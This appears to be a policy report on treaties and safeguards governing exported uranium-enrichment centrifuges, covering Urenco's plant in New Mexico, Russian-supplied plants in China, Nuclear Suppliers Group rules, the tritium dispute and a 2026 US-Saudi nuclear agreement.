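1. Staff record the machine's age, operating conditions and damage. The record concerns the production of enriched uranium and receives the designation Restricted Data.
2. A classifier, whom the NRC has approved and who works for the operator, compares the record with the guide.
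3. The failure falls within the expected range, so the record may go to Urenco. If it is leaving the United States, it travels through the NRC.

Now suppose that another centrifuge fails after only one year, with a crack of a type that the guide does not describe. The procedure becomes longer:

1. The classifier holds the record back and submits it to the American government through the NRC.
2. If the government thinks the information may be new, it consults Urenco and the European governments without showing them the record.
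3. Urenco tries to show that it already knows about such failures, perhaps by producing an old prototype test with the same crack.
4. If Urenco succeeds, it can receive the record. If the governments' consultations establish that the information is new, the Americans withhold it.
5. The governments then assess whether similar surprises are likely. If they are, the United States either looks for a practical way to keep the new data from Urenco or seeks a cooperation agreement that would allow it to send the data.

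The NRC also audits the process, annually or at another interval. It compares a broad random sample of the plant's data with the guide and may catch records that the classifier should have stopped.

ETC, which now makes the centrifuges, therefore learns less from Eunice than from plants in Europe. It can receive more examples of familiar failures, which should help it estimate how often they happen. But the Annex is meant to stop it from receiving records of unexpected failures, which a designer would most want to see. If the crack came from a manufacturing fault, centrifuges in Europe might have the same fault, and the delay could cost money or affect safety.

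The Annex calls the transfer of new data "a remote possibility". The Dutch government later said the European side had consistently held that everything generated by such a plant would come from European technology and be familiar to its makers. The United States nevertheless asked for the detailed procedure, according to the *Toelichtende Nota*.

The screening also has a gap, because it can control documents fairly well but not what Urenco's technical staff see while working at the plant. One of them may see the cracked rotor before the classifier sees any record of it. The Annex recognises this limitation and requires the Americans to withhold new data only "if Urenco has not already had access to it".

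All of this protects American secrets from the European supplier, whereas a black box protects the supplier's secrets from the recipient. A government negotiating a similar arrangement should expect the recipient state to have its own secrecy laws and settle early how the supplier will get the data it needs for maintenance.

### Renewal in 2025 and the survival clause

The treaty entered into force on 1 February 1995 for thirty years. Article XIV extends it automatically for fifteen more unless one side gives at least a year's notice that it wants to end the activities under the treaty, so notice was due by about the start of February 2024. The three European governments would have had to give notice together.

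The treaty very probably renewed on schedule in February 2025, extending its term to early 2040. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* records no termination, and Urenco still listed the treaty in its report for 2024. An automatic renewal need not produce a new document or announcement, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against renewal.

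Article XIV provides for "an additional period" of fifteen years, with no sign of a further extension. Urenco plans to keep installing cascades at the Eunice site until 2036, so the last of them could be only about four years old when the treaty expires. The governments will need another agreement if they want to keep sending centrifuges after that.

The main US obligations would continue after the treaty expired. Article XIV keeps the articles on peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection, transfers, classified information and trade secrets in force for as long as any of the technology, material or equipment remains in the United States or under its control. They can also end if the governments agree that the material and equipment are no longer usable for relevant nuclear activities.

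This is one of the treaty's most useful provisions for a supplier, because without it a recipient could wait for the treaty to end and then use the machines as it liked. The clause could last a very long time because technology includes know-how, and Americans will keep the knowledge they have gained from the documents even after an operator scraps the centrifuges.

Article II, which governs transfers to the United States and European access to the plant's data, would lapse because it is not on the list of surviving articles. So would the general duty to consult. The recipient would remain bound by its promises, but the supplier would lose its main source of data about the plant and its right to consultations about breaches. The drafters could have avoided this by including both provisions in the survival clause.

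### The Treaty of Paris and the plants after Eunice

The 1992 treaty covered only one plant and did not include France, so Eagle Rock, the plant Areva planned in Idaho, needed a new treaty. The four European governments and the United States signed it in Paris on 24 February 2011, and it entered into force on 31 January 2012. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012) gives the full text.

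Much of the wording comes from the Treaty of Washington, including the peaceful-use undertaking and the survival clause. Because the two were so alike, the Dutch foreign minister asked parliament to approve the new one tacitly (Rosenthal (2011), in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The main differences are these:

| Matter | Treaty of Washington | Treaty of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | One plant, now at Eunice | Other American plants that use ETC technology and belong to Urenco or Areva |
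| European parties | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | The same three and France |
| Safeguards equal to Europe's | "Best endeavors" to achieve them | As far as American safeguards agreements with the IAEA allow |
| Sending technology back | To any European party | To France if it came from France; otherwise to one or more of the other three |
| Access to classified information | The NRC or one European authority authorises it | A person's own country must clear them, and the NRC or the joint European agency must approve |
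| Reporting lost information | The United States reports to Europe | Each side reports to the other, but Europe need not report losses of information that did not originate in the United States |
| Extension after 30 years | One period of 15 years | Repeated periods of 15 years |

It is hard to say whether the safeguards clause became stronger. The Treaty of Paris drops the promise of "best endeavors", and its goal of equivalent safeguards applies only as far as the American agreements permit. But by then the United States had brought into force an Additional Protocol that widened the IAEA's powers of inspection. The Raad van State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation and treaties, asked for a fuller explanation of how the clause related to the American agreement with the IAEA.

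According to the English agreed minute in the Tractatenblad (2011), the United States must give advance notice if its agreement with the IAEA changes in substance, or if it means to move material to a place outside the safeguards list, in a way likely to affect material under the treaty. The European parties may then ask to consult, but they cannot block the change. These rights are weaker than the Dutch government suggested when it replied in the *Toelichtende Nota* that there could be no question of a unilateral reduction in safeguards, and that the European parties would watch any change closely.

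The minute also repeats that the treaty creates no additional duty to track centrifuge technology in the United States. It replaces the old list of countries that may receive uranium with a general rule that a country is eligible if it has a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement in force with the United States, subject to American law and the suppliers' guidelines. This saves the governments from updating a list, but again lets the United States largely decide which countries are eligible through its own agreements.

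The Annex became more complicated because Urenco and Areva were competitors that shared a supplier, ETC. Americans must now check separately whether data is new to Urenco, to Areva and to ETC. Data that ETC already knows may go to ETC, but its French staff may not see data that would be new to Areva, and its British, Dutch and German staff may not see data that would be new to Urenco. The classifier who checks the records must be an American citizen.

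Under the Treaty of Washington, the European governments can only give notice to end the treaty together. The French constitution requires France to be able to leave a treaty independently, so the Treaty of Paris lets France give notice on its own at the end of a term. If the notice comes from the European side, the remaining parties can agree in writing to continue.

At Urenco's request, the new Treaty of Paris excludes "the uranium enrichment facility located at Eunice". Urenco intends to build an additional plant on the same site, which could count either as part of that facility or as a new one. Most of the obligations would be the same under either treaty, but the two have different expiry dates and different rules on data, so the governments would do well to settle which treaty applies before the first new centrifuges arrive.

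Areva received an NRC licence for Eagle Rock in October 2011 but suspended the project for lack of money that December, a few weeks before the Treaty of Paris entered into force. It later abandoned the plant without building it. The treaty remained in place, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* records no termination.

The Areva treaty may yet cover its first plant. Orano, Areva's successor, chose a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 2024, and the American government awarded it $900 million in January 2026 towards new enrichment capacity. Orano expects to begin production in the early 2030s. The treaty's definition of Areva includes subsidiaries and legal successors, so it should cover a plant that Orano owns and equips with ETC centrifuges. Until such a plant opens, Eunice remains the only American plant to have operated under either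 treaty.

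## How Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China and had them inspected

Russia has supplied the centrifuges for four enrichment plants in China, which together can produce 1.5 million SWU a year. According to Zhang (2015), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Russia provided the machines and technical help, while the Chinese built the plants and operate them. Urenco, by contrast, runs its plant in New Mexico itself.

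The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) operates the plants. In the early 1990s it wanted to replace gaseous diffusion, an older and more expensive way of enriching uranium, but its own pilot centrifuge plant had not worked well. Russia needed the money. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004) describes an industry using little more than half its capacity and a Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) that depended on export income. A Russian participant told Bukharin, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good".

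### Contracts and start-up dates

Accounts of the deals give different years, mostly because they refer to different documents. Aladko (2023), in *Russia-China Cooperation in Nuclear Energy*, goes through the agreements between the governments, and Bukharin adds the first commercial contract:

- On 18 December 1992 the governments signed the basic agreement, during President Boris Yeltsin's first official visit to China.
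- In March 1993 the two sides signed a general contract for a plant near Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, to be built in two phases. This is probably what Zhang means by the 1993 agreement.
- On 23 July 1993 they signed an agreement on confidential information and the protection of equipment.
- On 27 December 1996 a protocol to the 1992 agreement added a third phase at Lanzhou, in Gansu province. Zhang dates this deal to 1996 in one passage and 1995 in another. China decided in 1995 to build the eight reactors that made the extra capacity necessary, which may explain the earlier date.
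- On 6 November 2007 another protocol added a fourth and final phase, at Hanzhong. A disagreement over its capacity had delayed the deal by more than a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and China deal on uranium, enrichment and power* (2007).
- In May 2008 the Russian export company Tenex signed the contract for technical assistance with the fourth phase. Bellona (2007) had already reported a Tenex deal for the plant the previous November.

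The start-up dates and centrifuge generations in the table are Zhang's. The numbers of machines follow from his figures for capacity.

| Phase | Site | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Start of operation | Centrifuge generation | Approximate number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Hanzhong | 0.2 | February 1997 | Sixth | 80,000 |
| II | Hanzhong | 0.3 | January 1999 | Sixth | 120,000 |
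| III | Lanzhou | 0.5 | July 2001 | Sixth | 200,000 |
| IV | Hanzhong | 0.5 | 2013, after trials in 2011 | Seventh and eighth | 120,000 to 156,000 |

Other sources give different dates for the start of the first two phases. Bukharin gives March 1997 and August 1998. World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges* puts the second phase in 2000, and the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* repeats trade-press dates of March 1998 and April 2000.

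The fourth phase shows how such differences can arise. Russia shipped the first centrifuges by May 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia ships centrifuges to China* (2009). Builders finished the plant in 2011, in November 2012 the Chinese regulator cleared it for the work done before uranium is fed in, and normal operation began in 2013. A writer could reasonably call any of the last three dates the start.

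The generation of the early machines is also uncertain. Bukharin thought they were possibly fifth-generation, while Zhang and Aladko say sixth. In about 1995 the Russian minister Victor Mikhailov described the technology as 15 years old. That fits the sixth generation better than the fifth, since Russia began installing sixth-generation machines in large numbers around 1984, while the fifth generation dates from the early 1970s.

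### Half a million small machines

Russian centrifuges of these generations are short. The rotor is about half a metre long, and the whole machine is less than a metre. The designers kept the rotor short to avoid the vibrations that trouble long ones. This makes the machine simpler and more reliable, but each one does little work. Zhang puts the output of a sixth-generation centrifuge at about 2.5 SWU a year, so a plant of 500,000 SWU needs

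500,000 ÷ 2.5 = 200,000 machines.

Russia has supplied China with between 520,000 and 556,000 centrifuges in total. The total is a range because the number in the fourth phase depends on whether the machines are seventh-generation, which produce an estimated 3.2 separative work units (SWU) a year each, or eighth-generation, which produce an estimated 4.2. By comparison, a plant with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year would need 10,000 of the 50-SWU machines in Holdren's example.

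Russian plants stack centrifuges in layers, usually three or four high, and each module has 20 centrifuges per layer. If the Lanzhou plant has three layers, as Zhang assumes, it holds about 3,300 modules.

The centrifuges were cheap. Bukharin reports an estimated price of $150 million for the first two phases at Hanzhong, or about $750 per centrifuge, including the rest of the equipment.

A supplier would have difficulty keeping track of so many machines. If a hundred centrifuges disappeared from a plant of 200,000, its output would fall by 0.05 percent, too little to detect by measuring the uranium. Someone would have to count the machines or check their serial numbers. A hundred centrifuges are far too few to make a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time, but an engineer would need only a handful to study the design. To produce the 10,000 SWU a year that Holdren gives for a simple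 bomb, a state would have to remove 4,000 machines, or 2 percent of the plant.

### What Russia sold and what it kept

In the first article of the 1992 agreement, Russia agreed to sell its technology and expertise for building and operating a centrifuge plant, and to provide documents, engineering advice and the main equipment. But Aladko finds that the arrangements did not transfer the centrifuge technology itself, because Russia wanted to keep its competitive edge. Nuclear Engineering International also reported, probably in 1998, that Russia was building Hanzhong as a turnkey plant without transferring technology.

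The same article of the agreement also allows the two sides to consider selling the technology later. Like the Treaty of Washington, the agreement permits black-box supply without requiring it.

China did receive the knowledge needed to operate the plants. Minatom started a pilot cascade in November 1994 to train Chinese workers, and the 2007 protocol provided for Chinese specialists to train in Russia. It is less clear who installed the centrifuges. "Turnkey" normally means the supplier hands over a plant ready to run, but Zhang says the Chinese built the facilities. Bukharin names the Russian enrichment plants at Novouralsk and Angarsk as the main ones involved in the construction. Chinese companies may have put up the buildings while Russian specialists installed the centrifuges or supervised the work.

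The rules on repair are not public. They would probably be in the commercial contracts, which do not appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether Chinese technicians may open a failed machine or must send it back to Russia. They may seldom need to do either. Bukharin gives sixth-generation centrifuges a design life of 15 years and reports that Russia expected them to run reliably for 30. When one fails, the plant loses a tiny fraction of its capacity, and the operator could leave it in place if the pipework allows it to be shut off.

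Russia hid some parts of the plants. Bukharin writes that covers protect the design of certain sensitive equipment, but that the centrifuges are not covered. A centrifuge's closed casing hides the rotor from someone walking past, but it would not stop a host willing to break its promises and open the casing.

Russia also protected itself by selling older models. Mikhailov said that by 2000 Russian plants would be moving to centrifuges with 1.5 to 2 times the output of those sold to China. If the first machines at Hanzhong were sixth-generation, Russia had been using the model for about 13 years when the plant opened. For the fourth phase, it supplied some eighth-generation machines, a model it had been installing at home for only about six years. This protection weakens if the buyer insists on newer models, which is likely if it has a growing industry of its own.

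The contracts restrict copying in several ways. The 1992 agreement requires China to protect confidential data and to obtain Russia's written consent before sharing it with anyone else. A general nuclear cooperation agreement of 1996 set terms for reproducing and re-exporting whatever Russia transferred. The 2007 protocol banned unauthorised reproduction or export of the centrifuge plants, their components and the know-how. By then CNNC had begun building a plant with its own centrifuges.

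None of these measures would stop a leak inside Russia. Bukharin reports that in 2000 Russian security officers caught a Chinese national in the Urals buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers. He does not say who the buyer worked for.

### Limits on use

Article 5 of the 1992 agreement bars China from using the equipment, materials or know-how for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or "any other military purpose". This ban covers submarine fuel more plainly than the Treaty of Washington does. China also may not transfer anything it receives out of its territory without Russia's written consent.

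Later rules repeat the ban on military use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024) finds similar wording in the 1996 cooperation agreement and in Russian export regulations first issued in 2000. For exports of nuclear material to a nuclear-weapon state, the regulations also require written guarantees from the recipient. Rosatom, the state company that succeeded Minatom, assesses these guarantees.

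Article 5 also lets Russia oversee how China uses the supplied equipment and technology, as long as this does not interfere with the construction or operation of the plant. The European governments have no such right in New Mexico. According to Aladko, the July 1993 agreement sets out the procedure and provides for Russian specialists to visit the enrichment process regularly. How often they go, what they may examine and what happens if they find a violation are not public.

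### Inspecting a plant whose machines are secret

The 1992 agreement and its protocols provided for IAEA safeguards on the first three phases. Like the United States, China accepts inspections voluntarily and lets the IAEA choose among the plants it offers. It offered these under an agreement it signed with the IAEA in 1988. The Russian text, the IAEA's *Соглашение от 20 сентября 1988 года* (1989), gives 18 September 1989 as the date it took effect.

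The Hexapartite Safeguards Project of the early 1980s had produced a method for inspecting centrifuge plants, but it did not fit Russian plants well. Panasyuk and colleagues explain in a 2001 paper, quoted by Bukharin, that Russian plants give the operator much more flexibility and that their pipework makes it possible to bypass an installed enrichment monitor. Bukharin adds that an operator can reportedly rearrange the cascades fairly easily by opening and closing valves. This could be much faster than re-piping a plant.

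Through the Tripartite Enrichment Project, Russia, China and the IAEA therefore developed a joint approach to inspecting plants with Russian centrifuges. Inspectors should be able to detect whether a plant has produced highly enriched uranium, whether it has produced more low-enriched uranium or enriched it further than the operator declared, and whether anyone has removed uranium from the declared stock.

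Inspectors do much of this work outside the cascade hall, where they can treat the centrifuges as a closed box and measure what goes in and comes out. Under the assumptions in Holdren's example, a plant of 500,000 SWU a year making 5 percent enriched uranium would take in about 806 tonnes of natural uranium annually and produce 69 tonnes of product and 737 tonnes of waste. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, sample their contents and check that both the total uranium and the uranium-235 add up. If someone has taken a tonne of product out of the declared stock, inspectors should find a shortage.

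This accounting would miss an operator who secretly fed in extra uranium and took out the product, because the declared quantities would still balance. Inspectors can look for this by calculating how much separative work the declared product required. If the plant could do 500,000 SWU but the declared product accounts for only 450,000, the operator has to explain the other 50,000, which would be enough for about five of Holdren's simple bombs. There may be an innocent explanation, such as cascades that were out of service.

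To find out, inspectors need to enter the hall. The tripartite approach includes:

- visual checks of the equipment and the surrounding area
- wiping surfaces for uranium particles, which can reveal higher enrichment than the operator declared
- collecting particles on special installed filters
- continuous monitoring of the flow and enrichment of the product
- seals or cameras at the hall's entrances and at the stations where uranium enters and leaves the process.

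None of these checks requires anyone to open a centrifuge. The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* describes how operators can protect their secrets during inspections. They can set fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the pipes but avoid the sensitive equipment, and store confidential design documents at the plant under the seals of both the state and the IAEA. Under the guide, operators may cover equipment only when restricting access to the area would not be enough. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, so operators need to keep these protections in place all the time. The guide is mainly about countries that must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the same methods would work in China.

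Inspections can still reveal how well the centrifuges perform, though not how to build them. Inspectors have to know a plant's capacity to judge whether the declared product accounts for all the work the plant could do. Anyone who also knows the number of centrifuges can divide the capacity by that number to find the average output of each.

Minatom, the Russian supplier, signed the tripartite safeguards agreement with the IAEA and China's Atomic Energy Authority. Russian engineers knew where the pipework would let an operator bypass a monitor, which outsiders would have struggled to work out. They also had an interest in keeping inspectors away from the design. It is unclear whether Russian staff take part in the IAEA's inspections. The IAEA tracks the uranium, while Russia's own visits under the 1993 agreement are for checking how China uses the technology.

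### Why the IAEA chose Hanzhong and not Lanzhou

China offered the first three phases for inspection, but the IAEA selected only the two at Hanzhong. Zhang, citing conversations with CNNC experts in 2014, says the agency was short of funds, the same reason Bukharin had given ten years earlier. Even at Hanzhong, the IAEA could not yet pay in 2001 for the design of the monitor that would measure flow and enrichment in the pipes.

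The agency had reason to economise on inspections at Lanzhou. They could not limit China's nuclear arsenal, because China had other enrichment plants that it used for military purposes and did not offer for inspection. Lanzhou might also have been harder to check. The old diffusion plant on the same site made weapons-grade uranium until 1979, and particles left from that time could confuse the results of surface sampling, but no source gives this as a reason for the decision.

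Zhang takes China's offer as a sign that the Russian-supplied plants are purely civilian. That is plausible, since China could not have known that the IAEA would decline to inspect Lanzhou. But the offer is weak evidence of what has happened there since the IAEA declined, because China has had no reason to expect inspectors.

The accounts of the offer do not mention the fourth phase, and Zhang does not list it as inspected. The IAEA therefore selected plants with only a third of the Russian-supplied capacity. China's total capacity was about 10 million SWU a year in 2025, according to the World Nuclear University (2025), so the inspected plants would make up about 5 percent of it.

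Russia obtained a promise of safeguards from China, and China kept it, but the IAEA did not inspect the plant at Lanzhou. A supplier state that wants to be sure of inspections should agree in advance on who will pay for them, or reserve the right to inspect the plants itself.

### Comparison with Urenco's plant in New Mexico

The European governments were supplying an ally, whereas Russia was supplying a neighbour that had recently been an adversary. Aladko notes that in the 1980s Chinese leaders put off serious talks about a Soviet reactor until Moscow dealt with several grievances, including its troops on the Chinese border. Russia's right of oversight is consistent with that history, although its need for money evidently outweighed its doubts.

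Minatom was also prepared to trust buyers that worried other governments far more than China did. In January 1995 it recorded its intention to negotiate the supply of an enrichment plant to Iran. The Russian government dropped the plan after it became public and the United States objected.

The legal basis of the Chinese plants is harder to study than the Treaty of Washington, which has long been public along with its annex and agreed minute. Aladko cites the 1992 agreement and its protocols from a 2008 issue of Russia's official treaty bulletin, published when three of the four phases were already running. She relies on an article by two Russian researchers for the 1993 agreement on confidentiality and visits, which suggests that the text of that agreement is still unpublished. Anyone using the Russian arrangement as a model can therefore read the main promises but not the procedures for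 checking them.

Urenco has little need for a treaty right to enter the plant at Eunice, because its own subsidiary runs it. Russia handed its plants in China over to CNNC, so it needed a written right to visit them. Tenex had met its obligations under the fourth-phase contract by 2014, and it is unclear whether Russian specialists still go to Hanzhong or Lanzhou.

The oldest machines at Hanzhong will reach the end of their expected 30-year life in 2027. CNNC can now replace them with its own centrifuges, which would leave Russia little reason to keep visiting.

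## What rights a supplier keeps after delivery, and how they are enforced

The Treaty of Washington and Russia's agreement with China both date from 1992, but the exporting governments did not adopt a common rule on black-box supply until 2011, when they revised the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These guidelines are the closest thing to standard terms for selling an enrichment plant. The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia, China, the United States and the four that supervise ETC.

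### The rights in the suppliers' guidelines

A government that follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines should secure these rights before it lets a centrifuge plant leave the country:

- An agreement between governments (paragraph 6(a)). A contract between companies is not enough. The recipient government has to promise non-explosive use, safeguards "in perpetuity" and controls on retransfer. It must also comply fully with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons.
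- An enrichment ceiling (7(a)). The promise not to enrich above 20 percent covers the delivered plant and any other plant that contains the supplied equipment or uses the supplied technology.
- Protection of the design (7(b)). This is the black-box rule, under which the supplier withholds the enabling technology.
- Consent to retransfer (9(b)). The recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass on the plant, its equipment or its technology. It also needs permission to transfer equipment of the same type that it has derived from what it bought.
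- Substitute verification, then return (4(a)). If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out other checks. If the recipient refuses them, it should let the supplier take back the items and any listed items derived from them.

The enrichment ceiling and the consent right also apply to copies, so a state that copied the delivered centrifuges would still have to keep enrichment in the copies below 20 percent and get the original supplier's consent before selling them. A supplier therefore keeps some rights if secrecy fails. To enforce them, it would have to prove that the new machines were copied from its own, and the recipient would be unlikely to let anyone open a centrifuge to check.

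The 20 percent ceiling is high for a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel. By the separative-work formula, with Holdren's assumptions, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent. A state that diverted 5 percent material would need roughly 2,900 more SWU to make one of Holdren's simple bombs, which 58 of his 50-SWU machines could supply in a year. Starting from 20 percent, it would need about 980 SWU, or 20 machines for a year. The guidelines let suppliers add their own conditions, so a supplier could insist on a 5 percent ceiling.

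### How the group agreed on the black-box rule

The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the 2011 conditions as a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the spread of Pakistan's nuclear technology. According to Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, the United States tried to get the group to refuse enrichment technology to every country that did not already have it. The other members would not agree, and the group settled on a list of criteria that a buyer could meet.

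The members had a draft, known as the "clean text", by November 2008 but could not agree on it. In *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, McGoldrick (2011) reported that they were still at an impasse in May 2011. McGoldrick, a former American negotiator, thought the problem was real but limited, because very few countries without enrichment had shown much interest in acquiring it. One of his options was to adopt only the draft's "objective" criteria, which suggests that members disagreed about tests that relied on a supplier's judgement. Areva's director of strategy had suggested the study, and Areva, which owned half of ETC, helped pay for it. Areva therefore had an interest in rules that would let it sell.

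The group's 46 members reached agreement the following month. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, calls the result a compromise between states that wanted to stop sensitive know-how from spreading and states that feared discrimination. Almost all commercial fuel processing took place in a few countries, so the others had reason to suspect that the rules would protect those countries' market as well as prevent proliferation.

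The text shows some of the bargaining behind it. The special arrangements for enrichment, including the black-box rule, "may not abrogate the rights" of states that meet the criteria, but suppliers may still consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. A recipient should have an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's powers of inspection, but a regional inspection arrangement can serve in the meantime. Nephew gives the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina as an example. India could not meet the criteria because it is outside the NPT. A Reuters report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Suppliers Tighten Trade Rules* (2011) said the decision might irritate India's government.

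The black-box rule applies immediately only to technologies that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Companies or states may develop a newer technology together, but the rule takes effect before they deploy a prototype.

The other exception lets partners in a joint enrichment enterprise share the enabling technology among themselves. This accommodates companies such as ETC, but it also means that a state that cannot get the drawings as a customer can ask to become a partner. To prevent this, a supplier has to control who may join the enterprise. The Cardiff treaty does so by requiring the four governments to approve any change in who controls ETC.

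### What the guidelines cannot enforce

The guidelines are not a treaty, so a supplier that ignores them breaks no international law by doing so. When the group's chairman announced the new rules in July 2011, he wrote that the governments would apply them "in accordance with their respective national legislation" (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands*, 2011). A recipient is bound only by what it has promised in its agreement with the supplier, so each right on the list has to be written into that agreement.

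If a supplier suspects a violation, the members consult and consider suspending deliveries. They may then agree to end nuclear trade with the recipient. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the group should hold a special meeting within a month. Habib and colleagues report an estimate that a prepared state could re-pipe a seized plant in two weeks, so the suppliers might not meet until after the state had started making bomb material.

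The members' main sanction is to cut off future trade. This could matter a great deal to a country that imports its reactor fuel, but it would matter less to a government that had already decided to build a bomb and accepted the consequences.

Most of the conditions also apply only to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so under the guidelines their suppliers need not obtain the 20 percent ceiling or the black-box terms. Only the controls on retransfer apply to sales to any state. At Eunice and in China, therefore, the suppliers' rights come almost entirely from their own agreements, and the suppliers cannot rely on the guidelines to fill gaps in them.

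### The dispute over tritium

It is hard to say whether the peaceful-use undertaking in the Treaty of Washington allows uranium from Eunice to fuel reactors that also make tritium for nuclear weapons. Every American nuclear warhead contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield. The government obtains it from power reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company. Operators replace some of the neutron-absorbing rods in the reactor core with rods containing lithium, part of which turns into tritium while the reactor generates electricity.

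By 2012 Urenco had a contract to enrich uranium at Eunice for TVA's Watts Bar and Sequoyah reactors. Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, set out the arguments over whether one of these reactors would still be using the uranium only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" if it also made tritium.

The Department of Energy took the strict view. In 1999 it accepted that reactors making tritium would not use fuel supplied under peaceful-use restrictions. In 2011 an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for warheads, took the same position on Urenco's uranium. In 2012 the department stated that tritium production needed American uranium enriched with American technology, and that the only operating plant that qualified was the old one at Paducah, Kentucky.

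Urenco took a looser view. In a May 2008 letter to the same agency, its lawyers briefly argued from the treaty's categories. Besides the enriched uranium, Article III restricts only special nuclear material made by using it, and tritium is not special nuclear material. If the restriction on the uranium already covered everything made with it, the treaty would not need to mention special nuclear material separately. On this reading, the drafters wanted to stop the plant's technology from producing the two main bomb materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and did not restrict tritium.

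The opposing argument is that the uranium "shall only be used" for peaceful purposes, and a reactor that burns it partly to make tritium for warheads also has a non-peaceful purpose. Because of the word "only", this would hold even if electricity is the reactor's main product, and whatever the legal category of the tritium. But this reading could be too broad. A military base might draw power from the same reactor, and the treaty would then seem to forbid ordinary sales of fuel to power companies.

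Garvey did not choose between these readings. He noted that American courts give great weight to the executive branch's interpretation of a treaty. But he could find no written legal analysis behind the department's position, which might have been a matter of policy. Outside companies appeared to have no way to force the department to change it.

The department's officials also relied on the 1996 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Euratom, which forbids use "for any military purpose". In a minute to that agreement, the parties specified that supplying a military base from the public grid counts as peaceful. This supports the strict view, because they would hardly have needed to specify it unless they thought the ban could cover indirect uses. However, the agreement may not apply at Eunice. It defines "equipment" as complete reactors and any other items that the parties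 jointly designate, and Garvey found no public designation of centrifuges.

The United States gave the undertaking to the British, Dutch and German governments, so they have the strongest claim to say what it means. Garvey's memo does not record their position. An interpretation that all four governments accepted would carry more weight than either side's analysis of the wording.

In 2012 the department's strict position prevailed, and uranium from Eunice was not eligible for reactors making tritium. The treaty's wording is the same in 2026, so it is still ambiguous. If the department still holds its position, the effect is more restrictive now, because Eunice has become the country's only commercial enrichment plant. Orano's proposed plant in Tennessee would not solve the problem if it used ETC centrifuges, since the Treaty of Paris contains the same peaceful-use undertaking.

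This dispute is a weak test of enforcement because the Europeans did not have to stop anyone. The recipient's own government applied the limit more strictly than the supplier company asked it to. If the department had adopted Urenco's reading, the Europeans' only procedure under the treaty would have been to consult. The treaty could at least have stated the obligation more clearly. An American agreement with Australia on laser enrichment forbids using the plant's output "for any military purpose", which leaves less room for argument about tritium. A treaty limiting the AI systems that people train on chips would raise the same drafting problem.

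### The American offer to Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that could lead to an American black-box enrichment plant in the kingdom. They signed a separate safeguards agreement alongside it, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons, so the suppliers' guidelines apply in full. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, it would do the same "as soon as possible".

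The agreement does not approve an enrichment plant. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation, the two governments first carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion, the step that turns uranium into a gas. They may then agree in writing to allow enrichment, and would have to negotiate the arrangements for it.

The idea that the US-Saudi nuclear deal would use a black box comes mainly from press reports. The Atlantic Council's *Experts react* cites a Wall Street Journal account of a plant on Saudi soil that American companies would run. This would be stricter than Russia's arrangement in China, where the recipient operates the plants. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) notes that the agreement itself contains no black-box terms. One contributor to the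 Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* reads the agreement as ruling out any transfer of sensitive enrichment information, but adds that it does not explain how black-boxing would work. Two side letters, which remain secret, may contain more detail.

The table compares the published terms with the suppliers' guidelines.

| Right | Suppliers' guidelines | American-Saudi agreement |
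|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No nuclear explosives | No military use |
| Enrichment ceiling | 20 percent | 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a second study |
| Protection of the design | Supplier withholds enabling technology | No published black-box terms |
| Retransfer | Supplier must consent | United States must consent |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol, or other suitable IAEA safeguards until one is in force | Extra IAEA inspections, only at sites of joint activity |
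| Return of items | If IAEA safeguards fail and the recipient refuses other checks | After a nuclear explosion or a breach of IAEA safeguards |

The American terms on use, enrichment level and retransfer are at least as strict as the guidelines. The right to demand items back comes from Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the American law that sets minimum terms for such agreements.

The terms on inspection are weaker, and they protect much better against misuse of the plant than against copying of the centrifuges. Under the bilateral safeguards agreement, the IAEA could enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors were already there. But Saudi Arabia has refused to accept an Additional Protocol, which would also let inspectors visit undeclared sites and workshops where no nuclear material is present. Without one, if Saudi engineers learned something from the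 black box and tried to build a centrifuge elsewhere, the IAEA would have no right to see their work until it involved uranium.

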